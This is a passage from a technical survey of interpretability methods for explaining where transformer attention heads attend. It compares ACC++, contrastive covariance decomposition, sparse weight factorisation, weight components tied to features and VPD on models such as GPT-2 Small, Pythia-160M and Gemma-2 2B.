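ACC++ combines each earlier component with each singular direction. For head 10.7, the 132 components and 64 directions give 8,448 candidate signals on each side. The method estimates how much each candidate raises the attention weight on a chosen token, including the effect of softmax, and removes the strongest ones until the weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats the procedure for the heads that wrote the removed signals. The method needs only one run of the model, with no comparison prompt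 and no training.

Most of the signals it finds use a single direction. Its circuits on the indirect object task are much smaller than those from ACC, the previous version of the method, which selected components and directions separately.

| Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
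| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

To label the signals, the researchers gave a language model the texts where each signal was strongest and asked for a short description. They then tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. It did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test covered 13,000 to 22,000 signals per model, but all of them came from 100 prompts for one task. A description only has to do better than chance to pass, so a vague one can pass.

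The individual circuits suggest why single-vector queries fail for name movers. GPT-2 Small's circuits fall into two groups, according to whether the right name comes first or second in the sentence. Head 9.9 reads different query-side signals in the two groups, and their cosine similarity is negative, so no fixed query vector could represent both. When the right name comes second, the main signal marks the "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, the descriptions are vaguer and refer to repeated or parallel structures. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depend more on the sentence's wording than on name order.

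ACC++ also works for models with rotary encoding, but it can't trace signals back through MLP layers. It can identify that an MLP wrote a signal, but not which earlier components caused the MLP to write it.

### Directions for a chosen property

The directions of an SVD depend only on the weights, so they may not correspond to anything a person would name. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* starts from a property that a researcher has chosen, such as whether a word belongs to a requested category. It collects queries $q$ with keys $k$ that match on this property and with keys that don't, and subtracts the averages of their products:

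$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k^\top \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k^\top \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

If everything else is the same on average, only the chosen property remains in $\Delta C$. An SVD of $\Delta C$ then shows how many dimensions the property takes up and which ones.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each took up one dimension. Swapping the keys' values in these five dimensions moved attention from one category to another far more than swapping them in five random dimensions did, but not all of the attention moved.

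In another test, the model had to identify which box contains an object such as jam. The object's place in the order of the list took up two or three dimensions, and its identity nine or ten. Swapping both moved most of the attention to a different box. The query splits into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder, so the score splits into three parts as well. In the plotted example, some of the score belongs to neither property. This leftover has the same role as the error term in the feature version, but here it can contain any property that nobody tested. In a toy model, the method also failed to separate two properties when together they needed more dimensions than the head had.

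### Splitting the weights into simpler parts

SVD gives each direction a weight on nearly every dimension of the residual stream. Three studies from 2026 look for simpler pieces. They define "simple" by the number of connections, by the features that go with each piece, or by how few pieces the model needs on a given text.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero. Unit $k$ consists of column $k$ of $A$ and row $k$ of $B$. For an input row vector $h$, it computes the number $hA_{:,k}$ and multiplies row $k$ of $B$ by it. Decomposing a head's query and key matrices this way turns the attention score into a sum over pairs of units.

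The fit gives more weight to the inputs that the model actually receives. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(W - AB)\|^2 = \text{tr}\left[(W-AB)^\top G\,(W-AB)\right], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\left[h^\top h\right]$$

so an error in a direction that real inputs rarely use costs little. Setting $G$ to the identity matrix removes the need for text. In a test on one MLP matrix with 75% of the weights removed, the version without text stayed closer to the original weights (a relative error of 0.366 instead of 0.415), but the version with text stayed closer to the model's behaviour.

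The most direct evidence on attention comes from one head, 9.3 in GPT-2 Small. Its attention pattern from the simplified weights differed from the real one by a mean KL divergence of only 0.0405. Removing one query unit moved much of the attention to the first token, and the resulting pattern had a divergence of 2.496 from the intact reconstruction. Yan and colleagues chose this head by searching the weights for strongly interacting units and testing the best candidates on prompts, so the approximation may well be worse for other heads.

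Their broad test replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small at once, which gave a loss of 3.90. Retraining the nonzero weights on 20.6 million tokens lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of weights needed 2.9 billion tokens to reach 3.45. However, the retrained weights no longer just approximate the original ones, and a similar loss does not show that each head attends to the same places.

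Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each component of a weight matrix to a feature. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream together with the weight components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A component is active only where its feature is active. For GPT-2 Small, they trained 442,368 components across 72 matrices and re-examined the indirect object circuit.

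In induction head 5.5, a query component is active on names, and a key component is active on tokens that follow names. Deleting this pair from the weights suppressed the induction pattern. In head 8.6, deleting another pair suppressed attention to the repeated name. Two components that feed this head come from 5.5 and from duplicate-token head 3.0, as earlier work on the circuit would suggest. These are selected cases with one attention pattern each. The components are also coarser than the circuit seems to require, since "token after a name" does not distinguish the token after "John" from the token after "Mary".

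The broad tests asked a language model to find the odd one out among five texts, four of which activated the same component. It succeeded 68% of the time for a matrix in GPT-2, 62% for one in Gemma-2 2B and 57% for one in Qwen3-8B, compared with 20% for guessing. Two of these matrices belong to MLPs and the third is an attention output matrix. None is a query or key matrix, so these scores provide little evidence of how well the method explains where heads attend.

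*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a method called VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. VPD requires that the model still work after the removal of any combination of the components it doesn't need on a given text. During training, an adversarial search picks the removals that do the most damage. Most attention components in this model span several heads, so a single head may not be the right unit for an input model. In one layer, a query component that is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs interacts with two key components, and one of these query-key pairs detects "it" followed by such a verb.

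Bushnaq and colleagues measure the interaction between a query component and a key component both from the weights alone and with data. For OV circuits, they also use a similarity measure that is weighted by the data. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the inputs, such a measure can take the form

$$\text{sim}(M, N) = \frac{\text{tr}(M\Sigma N^\top)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(M\Sigma M^\top)\;\text{tr}(N\Sigma N^\top)}}$$

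Weighting by input variance can change the sign of the similarity between two OV circuits. Suppose both circuits multiply one input direction by 10, but they multiply a second direction by 1 and −1 respectively. Without weighting, their similarity is 0.98. If real inputs have a thousand times less variance in the first direction than in the second, the weighted similarity is −0.82, because nearly all the variance is in the direction that the circuits multiply by opposite signs. The projection kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues does not use this weighting.

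Researchers dispute how well VPD works in larger models. Bushnaq and colleagues describe its components as highly interpretable in their small model. When Cao and colleagues ran it on the matrices from Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3-8B, the odd-one-out scores were 20% and 22%, at or barely above chance.

### Compared with token-based inputs

Nobody appears to have run all these methods on the same head with the same measure, so the results in the fidelity column below are not directly comparable.

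| Method | Cost and data | Coverage of the vocabulary | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token table | A few matrix products per head, no text | Every pair of tokens | Exact in the simplest one-layer models; 25% of head 10.7's effect from unembedding queries |
| Feature pairs | An autoencoder for each layer, trained on text | Every pair of features, but tokens only through the features they activate | Exact only with the error terms |
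| Singular directions | One decomposition per head, then one run per prompt | Only the tokens in the prompt | Exact with all directions; one to four usually reach the full preference in the Pythia-160M test |
| Sparse weight factors | A fit for each matrix, with little or no text | Only the tokens in the prompt | KL divergence of 0.0405 for one selected head |
| Components tied to features | Joint training, on 2 billion tokens in the broad tests | Only the tokens in the prompt | Selected pairs of components suppress known attention patterns |

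The main difference is that a token table can predict attention between two tokens that have never occurred together, while researchers have mostly used the other methods to explain attention that the model has already computed.

The two kinds of method can also work together. If $M$ holds a simplified vector for every token, such as its effective embedding, the attention table splits along the singular directions:

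$$M^\top W_{QK}\, M = \sum_k \sigma_k \left(M^\top u_k\right)\left(M^\top v_k\right)^\top$$

Each direction now has two lists with one number per token, showing which tokens activate it on the query side and on the key side. If three directions account for most of a GPT-2 Small head's behaviour, the lists for that head contain only about 300,000 numbers. Sorting the lists could let researchers label a direction without any text, the way Dunefsky and colleagues used token embeddings to recognise a feature for Polish surnames.

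This works only for directions that tokens activate on their own, which rules out the position signal that head 8.10 sends to head 9.9.
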